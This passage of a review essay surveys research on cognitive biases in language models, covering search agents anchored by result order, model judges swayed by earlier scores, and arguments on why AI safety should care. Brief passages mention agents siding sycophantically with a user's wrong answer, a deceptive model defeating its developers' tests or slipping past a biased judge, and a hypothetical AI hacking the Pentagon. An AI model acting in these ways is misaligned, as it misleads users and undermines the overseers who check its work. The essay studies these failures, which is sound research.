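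Asking for five estimates had no reliable effect on these judgements, but asking about the statements together did. GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet and both settings of Gemini rated the combined statement 2.3 to 3.4 points higher, relative to the simple one, when they rated the two in separate conversations than when they rated both in the same reply. Seeing the statements side by side may make the logical relation obvious, or it may remove the random variation between conversations. Some conjunction errors persist in recent models. Jhang reports that in the comparison by Imannezhad and colleagues, GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule in 18.8% of its judgements and people broke it in 58.5% of theirs.

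## Biases in agents that search and in models that grade other models

Most of the tests so far gave a model one question and scored the answer. An agent, a model that takes a series of actions toward a goal, also has to choose which evidence to look at. If it wrongly suspects that a database is slowing down a website, it may read only the database logs, and much of what it finds there will seem to support its suspicion. A single-question test misses this problem because the experimenter has already chosen the evidence.

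Small error rates also matter more in long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. A bias that spoiled 5% of decisions would ruin 64% of tasks with 20 decisions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same formula to relate accuracy to task length. A model has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

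The formula assumes that a model's mistakes are independent and that it never corrects them. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes can lead to new ones. They had models look up numbers and keep a running total, and they inserted errors into the record of earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. Reasoning may help less in research, though, because research gives a model more chance to form a mistaken theory than adding numbers does.

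### Searching for an answer in invented documents

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) reports the most detailed test of search agents. A program generated 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with a question, a known answer and 19 to 29 short documents. The people and events were invented, so models could not answer from memory. An agent could search by keyword, which returned a few words from each of up to three documents, or open a document and read all of it. It could take only a fixed number of these actions before answering.

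One question asked who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents supported the right answer, Ines Ashdown, and two named Maren Morrow. The first page of search results always showed one document for each name and one unrelated document. The researchers changed only which name came first, so this tested anchoring on an item rather than a number.

Of the other two tests, one gave agents a record of searches that led nowhere, and the other gave them a wrong suggestion from the user. The table shows the harm in percentage points for all ten models. The first two columns show the increase in wrong answers when the misleading document came first, the third shows the drop in how often agents found the productive line of search, and the last shows the loss of accuracy.

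| Model | Misleading document first, agent searches | Misleading document first, all evidence supplied | Dead-end record | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 15.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 7.5 | −1.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | −2.0 |
| Fable 5 | 9.6 (uncertain) | 0.0 | not run | excluded |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 3.6 | 43.5 |
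| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 63.5 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 17.4 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 21.5 |

When agents had to search, the order of the search results clearly affected nine of the ten models. The tenth, Fable 5, returned so many empty responses that the true effect of order on it could have been anywhere from −8.5 to +28.5 points. When the models instead received the full text of all five relevant documents at the start, order clearly affected only Qwen3-Next.

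This contrast does not prove that searching makes models more biased. When the model saw all five documents, three supported the right answer and two supported the wrong one. When the agent searched, the first page of results had one source for each name, and its three actions were too few to open all five documents. An agent that had to break a tie might reasonably pick the first result, because ordinary search engines rank better results higher. But it could also have reported that the sources disagreed.

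Many agents declined to choose, which complicates the comparison between models. GLM-5 declined in 89% of trials and Sonnet 4.6 in 67%. Xiao and Yu counted these trials as having no wrong answer, so GLM-5's effect of 7.6 points looks small. But when the misleading document came first, GLM-5 chose an answer in fewer than 9% of trials, and nearly all of those answers were wrong.

Opus 5's results show how an agent's choice of what to read can matter. In 58 of the 200 trials with the misleading document first, it opened a document supporting the right answer, and it never gave the wrong answer in those trials. In the other 142, it gave the wrong answer 43% of the time. An audit found that some responses counted as wrong had only mentioned the wrong name, and removing those lowers the figure to 37%. However, Opus 5 decided when to open the supporting document, so it may have done so mainly when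 it already had doubts.

Some models often gave the wrong answer even after opening the right document. GPT-5.6 Sol opened it in 193 trials and still answered wrongly in 69% of them, and MiniMax M2.5 opened it in 181 and answered wrongly in 66%. A developer who checked only whether these agents had opened sources on both sides would have missed most of their errors.

### Following a dead end

In the sunk-cost test, one question asked which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials had founded. Four documents formed a trail from the event to the curator's delegation, then to the curator and the organization. A second trail started with the organizing committee and ended at an unrelated organization. Xiao and Yu gave the agent a record of ten searches along the second trail, as if it had made them itself. They then checked whether any of the agent's own searches returned mostly documents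 from the first trail.

Any long record might distract an agent, so the researchers also tested a record of ten searches through irrelevant documents, about as long as the dead-end record. Qwen3-Next found the productive trail every time with no record, 87% of the time with the irrelevant record, and 23.5% of the time with the dead-end record. The length of the record accounts for 13 points of the drop, and its content accounts for the other 63.5.

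The dead-end record made eight of the nine models tested less likely to find the productive trail, but seven of those eight still found it more than 80% of the time. The record did not affect MiniMax M2.5, the model most affected by the order of results. The researchers could not run this test on Fable 5 because its safety filter blocks invented records of tool use.

These results look like a sunk-cost effect but may have another cause. People are more likely to persist when they feel responsible for the original decision, but when Xiao and Yu described the same searches as another assistant's work, no model changed course detectably more often. The models may have continued the pattern of the earlier searches. The prompt also told them to continue from where they had left off, which a model could take as an instruction to keep searching in the same direction.

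Tests with single questions had shown little sign of this. Kraishan's average effect for escalation of commitment was slightly opposite to the human one. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect when the open model gpt-oss-120B answered short questions about failing projects.

How biased a model is can depend heavily on the setting. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, had OpenAI's o4-mini invest $10 million in one of two company divisions and later divide another $20 million between them. The model gave its first choice an average of $4.65 million if that division had done badly and $14.41 million if it had done well. But when two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they escalated their commitment in 99.2% of trials. When one copy was in charge and the other only advised, the rate was 46.2%.

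None of these single-question results came from the ten models that Xiao and Yu tested, so the comparison can't show that acting as an agent causes the bias. It does show that a model can pass a single-question sunk-cost test and still persist with a failing plan in another setting.

### When the user suggests a wrong answer

In the test of confirmation bias, a user asked an agent who wrote the fictional Tannerholt Meridian Tables. In one version, the user also said they thought it was Maren Corvane but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. Three first-hand records from the time named the real author, and three later records named Corvane. Unlike in the test of result order, the quality of the sources gave the agent a reason to prefer the right answer.

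The suggestion lowered accuracy in six of the nine models with usable results, but in different ways. GPT-5.6 Luna's searches found evidence for the real author in 76% of trials without the suggestion and 20.5% with it. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 75.5% to 34.5%. With the suggestion, both models put Corvane's name in most of their searches, and the keyword tool favoured documents that contained it. A better search engine might have returned more of the opposing evidence. Sol never gave the suggested answer in the 66 trials where it opened that evidence.

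Qwen3-Next usually found the opposing evidence but often didn't open it. It opened at least one opposing document in 58% of trials when the user suggested no answer, and in 25.5% when the user suggested one. Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 usually opened the evidence but sometimes sided with the user anyway. Haiku 4.5 gave the suggested answer in 18% of the trials in which it had opened the evidence, compared with 5% when the user had suggested nothing. The corresponding figures were 25% and 1% for GLM-5, and 45% and 23% for MiniMax M2.5. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

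Some of this could be sycophancy instead of confirmation bias. When the agents had to state their own first guess before searching, only GLM-5's accuracy changed detectably, and it improved. So the user's opinion seems to have caused most of the harm. But a model has little reason to believe its own guess about who wrote a fictional book, so this is a weak test of whether agents defend theories formed from evidence.

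Xiao and Yu also tried two remedies on six of the models. They told the agents either to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis or to open at least one source for each candidate. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the user had suggested the wrong answer.

| Model | Search for evidence against | Read both sides |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +16.5 |
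| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The instruction to search for opposing evidence helped four models, but not always by making them read more of it. GLM-5 gained 30.1 points although it opened the opposing evidence only 1.5 points more often. MiniMax M2.5 opened it 7 points more often and became less accurate. Perhaps an agent already leaning toward the right answer responds to the instruction by looking for reasons to doubt that answer. Developers would therefore need to test the instruction on each model before relying on it.

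All of these experiments are far simpler than real research. Half of the documents had about 18 words or fewer, and the search tool only matched keywords. We can't use the percentages to estimate how often agents make these mistakes on the web, where pages are longer and evidence rarely divides so neatly into two sides. The experiments are more useful for finding where a particular model goes wrong.

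A user can also affect a model without suggesting an answer. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested eight models for nine biases, using business scenarios by Malberg and colleagues. Each model was given the decision on its own, after a neutral message from the user, or after a message in which the user reasoned in a biased way. The biased messages paired every user bias with every bias under test, which made 24,300 cases.

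An earlier message, whether neutral or biased, tended to raise the models' bias scores. A neutral message raised the average score in seven of the eight models, by 0.019 to 0.086, but lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's by 0.101. Biased messages mostly had a smaller effect. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, averaged 0.350 with no earlier message, 0.436 after a neutral one and 0.401 after a biased one. A user who showed a particular bias, such as anchoring, did not make the model especially prone to that bias. The planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take) was an exception, because biased messages increased it in all eight models.

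The averages that Weerasekara and colleagues report ignore the direction of the scores, as the ranking by Malberg and colleagues does, so they can count erratic answers as bias. The study covered one exchange, so it can't show whether the effect grows over a long conversation, and the models it tested are now old. But it gives a reason to test models in conversation as well as on isolated questions.

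### Testing a guess by trying to break it

An agent may have to choose experiments as well as documents. In a 1960 study, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects the rule is "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" both times. Trying 1, 2, 3 would also get a "yes", which would prove the guess wrong.

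Wason found that the 6 of 29 people whose first announced rule was correct tested 1.79 sets that their current guess ruled out for every set that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models 80 puzzles of this kind. A model alternated for 45 rounds between stating a guess and testing three numbers. The researchers compared eleven set-ups, six of which reasoned before answering. One Qwen model counted as two set-ups because it was tested with reasoning on and off. All eleven mostly tested numbers that fitted their guesses. Their ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and they found the rule in 6% to 73% of puzzles.

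Switching on reasoning for Qwen3-32B raised its success rate from 33% to 41%, but its ratio of tests against its guess to tests that fitted it fell from 0.50 to 0.14. So the longer reasoning helped in some other way, perhaps by helping the model think of better rules or make better use of the replies.

A model can have a low ratio and still be using a good strategy. Suppose the hidden rule is that all three numbers end in 1, and the model guesses that they are all odd. Testing 3, 5, 7 fits the guess, gets a "no" and proves the guess wrong. Psychologists have raised this objection to Wason's measure since the 1980s. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that their hidden rules were generally broad, but the test puzzles included some narrow ones, such as "all three numbers are cubes".

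They also tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. The first is to have the model pick a feature of the example and test numbers with the opposite feature. The second is to have it find two rules, one for sets that fit and another for sets that don't. In the six set-ups with reasoning, average success rose from 42% to about 56% across the two remedies. Without reasoning, the first remedy raised average success from 19% to 25%, while the second lowered it to 13%.

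The improvement can carry over to other tasks. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on tests it had proposed under the "opposites" instruction, then removed the instruction. The trained model did better on the number puzzles and on a different game, in which it had to work out which objects switch on a machine. With up to five chances to revise answers that the researchers had marked wrong, it also solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 33% for the original model. The larger Qwen3-32B also improved on the mathematics, but by too little to rule out chance. These results are more encouraging than those of the alignment training that improved behaviour only in narrow contexts, although all of these tasks gave clear feedback on mistakes.

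Agents often neglect evidence in more realistic work too. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs of agents on tasks such as identifying a chemical from test results. The agents gathered evidence and then failed to use it in 68% of the records, and revised a belief because of contrary evidence in 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models tested, labelled the steps. The researchers did not analyse human scientists in the same way, so the results do not show whether humans would have done better.

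Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested newer models, including Opus 5.5, on biology questions with real data. They altered the data files to support a different answer from the original. Claude agents followed the altered data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, so there is little sign that the agents distrusted the data, as a scientist sensibly might when data contradict well-known biology.

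The agents seem to have been capable of the analysis. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten questions with meaningless codes, the share of runs that followed the altered data rose from 58% to 93%. The models' existing knowledge had apparently interfered with their use of the data, much as a conclusion's believability interferes with judging whether it follows logically in tests of belief bias.

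### When one model grades another

A *model judge* is a language model that grades another model's output. Developers use model judges to score answers, filter content and decide whether work needs another revision. The judge can often see an earlier judge's decision. A second grade is meant to be an independent opinion, and it isn't one if the earlier score pulls it up or down.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured anchoring in eight judge models. The judges graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Each judge graded each text under three conditions: alone, with a note that it was a revision, and with that note plus an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew the earlier score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text. They repeated every combination of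 judge, text and condition 100 times at each of four temperatures, for a total of 192,000 calls.

Seven of the eight judges gave lower grades when they saw the earlier score and the rest of the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points, GPT-4.1's by 0.41 and Llama-3.1-8B's by only 0.01. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1. The effect was weakest when the judges reviewed code.

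Anchoring may not fully explain this. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 nearly always gave a 5 when it saw only the text and a 4 when it also saw a low earlier score, and it made little difference whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. Under anchoring, a lower earlier score should lower the grade more. The judge may instead have treated any failing score as a sign that something was wrong with the text. On another task, its grades did rise with the earlier score, so both effects may occur.

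A judge could reasonably trust a real colleague's score, and these judges were not told that the scores were random. But averaging the two scores would then count the colleague's opinion twice.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on a company's data about 441 messaging campaigns, which people had labelled as compliant or as breaking the rules in one of two ways. An older model had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those mistakes when it did not see the old label and 11.3% when it did, so seeing the label nearly halved the corrections. For the other 219 campaigns, the researchers supplied a false label. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without a label, and it switched to the false label on 17 of those, or about 10%.

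The researchers tried two remedies, and neither worked in every case. On one summarizing task, warning GPT-4.1 to ignore earlier scores barely changed the drop in its grades, and telling it to reason step by step increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63. On the campaigns with false labels, the warning did work, and accuracy was 74.4% with or without the label. Step-by-step reasoning had no clear effect there. The researchers' main advice is to remove earlier scores from the prompt when the judge doesn't need them.

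An expected answer can mislead a judge in the same way. Zhang and Li gave model judges the original answer to each biology question and a record of the agent's analysis, without telling them that the data had changed. When the altered data supported a new answer, the judges usually scored an agent that ignored the data higher than one that followed it. The original answer misled a GPT judge as easily as a Claude one. In a sense the judges were following instructions, since they had been given the wrong answer to grade against. When asked to grade whether the answer followed from the data, they more often preferred the agent that had followed it.

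A judge model helps to the extent that it catches the mistakes an agent tends to make. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of tasks. A judge that misses one in ten of these mistakes leaves an undetected error in 1% of tasks, while one that shares the agent's bias and misses six in ten leaves an undetected error in 6%. Adding more judges with the same bias may barely lower that 6%, especially if each one sees the previous verdict.

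The judge's overall accuracy won't reveal this problem if most of its test cases are easy. A developer can measure the problem more directly by planting the kinds of errors the agent tends to make and counting how many the judge catches, first without seeing the agent's conclusion and then after seeing it.

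## The argument that AI safety should attend to these biases

Writers on catastrophic risk took an interest in cognitive biases long before anyone looked for them in language models, because the people judging the risks were biased. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an early writer on the dangers of AI, reviewed research on these biases for people who assess threats such as asteroids, engineered viruses and AI. He reasoned that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, so if it is destroyed, it will probably be by mistake.

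### Bias in the people who judge the risk

No one alive has lived through a human extinction, so people who judge likelihood by what comes easily to mind may underestimate the risk. On a smaller scale, people who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. When dams stop the small floods, people take fewer precautions, and the rare large floods then do enough extra harm to raise the average yearly damage.

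Vivid details also distort people's sense of danger. In one experiment, business students about to travel to Bangkok said how much they would pay for insurance against terrorism. They offered an average of $17.19 for cover on the flight home, $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the whole trip, although each policy covered everything in the one before.

A detailed reassurance can mislead people in the same way, because each extra detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to be true. Suppose someone says that a technology is safe because five things will go right, and each has a 90% chance. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them go right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

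People are also too sure of their answers. When Alpert and Raiffa asked people for ranges they were 98% sure contained the right figure, 42.6% of the right figures fell outside the ranges. In a second experiment, feedback and a long explanation of the problem cut the failure rate from 34% to 19%, still far above the 2% expected of people who judge their own certainty well. Yudkowsky admitted to a similar mistake, having once given AI a 90% chance of arriving between 2005 and 2025. Even large payments do not usually cure a bias, because people don't know how to do better. Yudkowsky concluded that people would reason no better with humanity's survival at stake.

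The chapter ends with a warning against using psychology to win arguments. How fast a machine's intelligence might grow is a technical question, and showing that an opponent is biased does not answer it.

*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (Herd, 2026) applies the same concern to disagreements among AI safety researchers. Seth Herd, a neuroscientist who studied cognitive biases before moving to AI safety in 2022, argues that expertise does not usually reduce confirmation bias and that more thinking can make it worse. In a 2006 study of political arguments, people with strong beliefs and more knowledge spent 25–50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, and mostly used the extra time to find fault with them.

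The measured effect of confirmation bias on any one step of reasoning is often only about 10%. But the bias affects how people frame a question, which evidence they look for, how they rate that evidence and what they remember, and the people they trust have the same biases. Herd multiplies rough factors for eight such influences and estimates that a belief that deserves 50% confidence ends up at 69% for someone who reads both sides carefully but is otherwise ordinary, and at 86% for a typical person.

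Herd calls these figures very rough. Several are guesses, and at least one of the others depends on a doubtful step. Across many studies, people were nearly twice as likely to choose evidence that agreed with them as evidence that didn't, and Herd infers that this nearly doubles the odds they give to the belief. But the effect depends on how strong the evidence is. Suppose someone reads four articles for a belief and two against it. The two extra articles raise the odds by a factor of 1.21 (1.1²) if each article should shift them by a factor of 1.1, but by a factor of four if each should shift them by a factor of two.

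How people set up a question may matter as much as the evidence they read. Herd compares two estimates of AI risk, from 2021 and 2022. Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for AI to cause an existential catastrophe, and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5%. Nate Soares listed three conditions that must all hold for AI to go well, and put the chance of disaster above 90%. Moderate probabilities for each step can produce figures this far apart. Six steps with a 61% chance each give a 5% chance of catastrophe, while three conditions with a 46% chance each give a 90% chance of disaster.

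Letting AI systems do some of the judging may only partly solve these problems, because language models learned from the writing of people who reason in these ways and may have some of the same faults. AI judges are still appealing because a developer could have a model try both ways of setting up the question every time, and the model would have no career or friendships to protect.

### Rationality learned by imitation

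A machine learning researcher who writes as OneManyNone raised a version of this problem in *We Shouldn’t Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* (2023), a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. OneManyNone suggested that a language model might not want anything, whereas much earlier writing on AI risk had imagined a machine with a fixed goal and ever greater intelligence, like the philosopher Nick Bostrom's AI that will do anything to make more paperclips.

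The argument starts from pretraining, which rewards a language model for producing good reasoning only where good reasoning comes next in the text. A model trained on records of chess games, for example, only learns to predict the next move, and the training penalty is the same whether the player goes on to win or lose. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, instead learned from winning and losing. OneManyNone called a language model's rationality brittle because a model that reasons well is imitating good reasoning and could start imitating something else.

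The post's main example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had written angry replies to a user and declared its love for a reporter. In a similar lapse, a capable model that slipped into imitating an angry person might adopt a harmful aim for no good reason and then pursue it with its full skill, whereas a face recognition system that picks out the wrong person does not go on to act on its mistake. OneManyNone imagined a superintelligent system that hacks into the Pentagon just because it happened to set itself that task.

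OneManyNone did not claim that this was the biggest danger, and thought that developers could probably train out emotional behaviour fairly easily.

Most commenters accepted that models can be irrational, but some disputed the explanation. One argued that predicting text can produce reasoning that is not imitation. Writers often give the answer to a problem without the working, so a model that predicts the answer must develop its own method, which may be less brittle than a copy of human reasoning. OneManyNone answered that irrational failures would probably become rarer as models improved, but that nothing guaranteed they would disappear before AI matched human intelligence.

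Another comment compared a model's predictions to human intuition, which it called highly rational apart from some bugs. OneManyNone replied that the bugs were "probably something the AI risk community should take seriously". The discussion came no closer to cognitive biases, because the post is mainly about emotions and goals.

Another objection was that the main threat came from systems that learn chiefly by trial and error for a reward. OneManyNone thought such systems were unlikely to reach human-level intelligence soon. Since then, the two approaches have partly merged, because developers now also reward language models for correct answers after pretraining. This training promotes good reasoning on questions whose answers a computer can check, so the post's argument now applies best to other questions.

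Later experiments give some support to the claim about brittleness. Several models that solved the Monty Hall problem gave the same answer to a changed version for which that answer was wrong. There is less support for the idea that a model would competently pursue an arbitrary aim. The search agents that kept looking for a name the user had wrongly suggested were still trying to answer the user's question.

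### The argument in four premises

A more general argument for taking cognitive biases seriously does not depend on chatbots that sound angry. It has four premises:

1. Models' errors are systematic, so similar situations tend to produce the same mistake.
2. At least some of these errors survive as models become more capable.
3. Copies of a model share its errors.
4. People let models make or check decisions with serious consequences.

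If all four are true, a mistake that would be minor in one conversation can recur across thousands of decisions and get past the systems meant to catch it.

The evidence for the first premise is good, as long as "systematic" errors don't have to match human ones. Kraishan found that framing shifted models' choices in the opposite direction from people's, but an error like that is still predictable. The second premise holds for only some biases. GPT-4 rarely made the errors that GPT-3 had made on reflection problems, but in 2026 the order of search results still clearly affected nine of the ten agents that Xiao and Yu tested. The fourth premise depends on how people use AI. Developers already use agents for research and model judges to grade work, although many of those tasks have low stakes.

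Much of the argument's force comes from the third premise. Suppose nine reviewers vote on whether a plan is safe, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least five of them are. The chance of that is

Σ C(9, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 5 to 9,

which is about 2%. Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k reviewers out of nine. If the nine always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and eight of the reviewers add nothing.

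A majority vote can't correct mistakes that all the reviewers share, even if their other mistakes are independent. Suppose a common blind spot misleads all nine reviewers on 10% of plans, and each also makes independent mistakes on the remaining plans, for an overall error rate of 20% per reviewer. The majority is then wrong about 10.1% of the time. Adding another 90 reviewers would only lower that to 10%.

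Sampling makes the answers of nine copies of one model vary, so the copies do not behave exactly like one reviewer. A majority vote helps if each copy has a 20% chance of misjudging any given plan, but it does almost nothing if the model reliably misjudges one plan in five and gets the others right. If each copy misjudges a particular plan 70% of the time, the majority is wrong about 90% of the time, so voting makes an error more likely.

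People share biases too. If 85% of undergraduates get the Linda problem wrong, a majority vote among nine of them will be wrong more than 99% of the time. But human reviewers differ in training and experience, and an organization can choose them for those differences, whereas one model may do the work of thousands of reviewers.

Using models from several companies should help, though perhaps not by much. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that models' errors become more alike as the models get larger and more capable.

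### Objections

One objection is that a biased system can be inaccurate without being *misaligned*, that is, without having aims its developers did not intend. On this view, anchoring is an ordinary defect that product teams can fix, because it gives a model no incentive to hide its mistakes or resist correction. The objection concludes that safety researchers should concentrate on models with the wrong aims.

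That difference affects how hard a problem is to fix, but it has little bearing on how much harm an error does. The code that Codex wrote for Jones and Steinhardt would have deleted the wrong files, though nobody suggested that the model had a harmful goal. Bias in one model can also hide misalignment in another. A model judge that accepts plausible explanations too easily will pass a deceptive agent as readily as a mistaken one. If developers train on that judge's scores, they may reward the deception.

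Some biases are also hard to classify as either mistakes or unintended aims. Sycophancy makes a model's answers inaccurate, but it arises because training rewarded the model for pleasing raters, which is not what developers wanted. A tester who sees only a model's answers may be unable to tell whether the model consistently chooses the wrong option because of a mistaken belief or an unintended aim.

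Another objection is that developers will remove errors that hurt performance anyway, because a bias that makes a model fail will lower its reward in training. Newer models answer questions about probability better, which suggests that training has already reduced some biases. Yudkowsky's point that paying people does not cure their biases does not answer this objection, because payment does not teach a person a better method, whereas training changes the network.

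Training removes an error only if the error lowers the model's score. A framing effect may not lower it, because the choice made under each wording can be reasonable on its own. A biased answer can also score higher if raters like it.

Training can also miss rare disasters. Yudkowsky gives the example of an investment with a 98% chance of earning $10 and a 2% chance of losing $1,000, which loses $10.20 on average. A model that made this investment 50 times in training would have a 36% chance of never incurring a loss. Training would then have rewarded the bad decision every time.

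Careful checking also takes time. A developer can make an agent look for contrary evidence before an important decision, but later training that rewards finishing tasks quickly may weaken this check unless it improves results often enough to justify the extra time. The check is most valuable for rare, serious decisions, which training tasks are least likely to include.

One could also argue that human-like errors are the least worrying kind, because psychologists have described them for decades and testers know where to look. For example, Jones and Steinhardt predicted the file-deletion failure from a human error. Remedies that psychologists had designed for people also helped reasoning models find hidden number rules.

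However, knowing about a bias does not make it easy to notice or avoid. Hindsight bias, for example, makes an event seem more predictable to people who know it happened. Yudkowsky describes an experiment, based on a real legal case, about whether a city should have foreseen a flood. Only 24% of people who did not know about the flood thought the risk justified precautions. Among those who knew, 57% found the city negligent. In a third group, who knew about the flood and were explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias, 56% found the city negligent.

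A person who shares a model's bias may make the same mistake when checking its work, even after a warning. Dasgupta and colleagues raised this worry about belief bias. But many of the models' errors aren't human-like. OneManyNone ended a 2023 post by pointing out that imitating people is only one way a model can become irrational.

The hardest objection to answer is that researchers' time is limited and other problems deserve it more. A model that deliberately deceived its developers would try to defeat their tests, while a model with an anchoring bias makes the same mistake whether or not it is being tested. Errors that no human would make may also be more dangerous than human-like ones, because nobody has a list of them.

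Detecting deception is a higher priority than reducing anchoring, but the two tasks overlap when developers use models to look for deception, because a model that is swayed by an earlier verdict is a worse detector. Basic tests for bias also require few resources, so they take little away from other work.

How much effort each problem deserves depends partly on whether capable systems tend to fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by making scattered mistakes that serve no aim.

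### The "hot mess" hypothesis

In 2023, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, now a researcher at Anthropic, proposed the *hot mess* hypothesis, which holds that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour becomes less coherent and harder to describe as the pursuit of a single goal. He therefore predicted that their mistakes would be scattered. His evidence was a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This may partly reflect how much the judges knew about each entity, since an insect can seem single-minded to people who have rarely watched one, while a famous person's contradictions are well known.

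Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, tested the idea on language models by splitting their errors into a consistent part and a random part. If a model answers the same numerical question many times, then

average squared error = (average answer − correct answer)² + variance of the answers.

The first term is the square of the statistical bias, and the second measures how much the answers scatter. Suppose the correct answer is 100, and a model's answers average 110 with a standard deviation of 5. The error is 10² + 5² = 125, and scatter accounts for 25/125, or 20%. With a standard deviation of 20, the error is 500 and scatter accounts for 80%. Hägele and colleagues call scatter's share of the error *error-incoherence*. For multiple-choice questions, they split the error similarly, into how far the model's average probabilities are from the correct answer and how far each run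 is from that average.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs for each question. On every type of task, the models' answers became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain some of this. But longer runs were also substantially more incoherent than shorter runs on the same science questions and programming tasks, although about equally accurate.

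Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. So a long run may be a sign that the model is struggling rather than the cause of its inconsistent answers.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their consistent error fell faster than their random error. They seem to have learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move toward it steadily.

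The researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. This fits OneManyNone's suggestion that a model may have no well-defined goal, but it doesn't support the other half of the argument, because a model that becomes less consistent as it acts would be bad at pursuing an arbitrary aim.

Error-incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that is random, though, so it can rise while the model becomes safer. If a larger model cuts the consistent part of its error from 80 to 8 and the random part from 20 to 12, its total error falls from 100 to 20, but its incoherence rises from 20% to 60%. Most of the tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues saw no serious mismatch between what developers had rewarded and what they wanted. They warn that where there is a mismatch, the consistent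 error it causes could dominate as models improve.

Cognitive biases can still matter if most errors are random, because developers can reduce random errors by averaging, but not consistent ones. In a test with o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues averaged the probabilities from up to 32 answers to the same question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias did not change. In the numerical example with an error of 500, averaging 16 answers would cut the random part from 400 to 25 and leave the consistent part at 100, so most of the remaining error would be consistent. But an agent often can't use averaging, because it can't undo an action and try again.

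A cognitive bias can also look like random error if the experimenter varies the cue that triggers it. Suppose a high number in the prompt raises a model's otherwise correct estimate by 10 and a low number lowers it by 10. If half the runs include each number, the average is correct and the whole error counts as variance. If every run includes the high number, the whole error counts as bias, although the model is no more prone to anchoring than before. When nine copies of a model review the same document, they all see the same misleading figure, so the error it causes counts as bias too. Hägele and colleagues varied the example questions in some of their prompts, so any effect of those examples would count as variance in their results.

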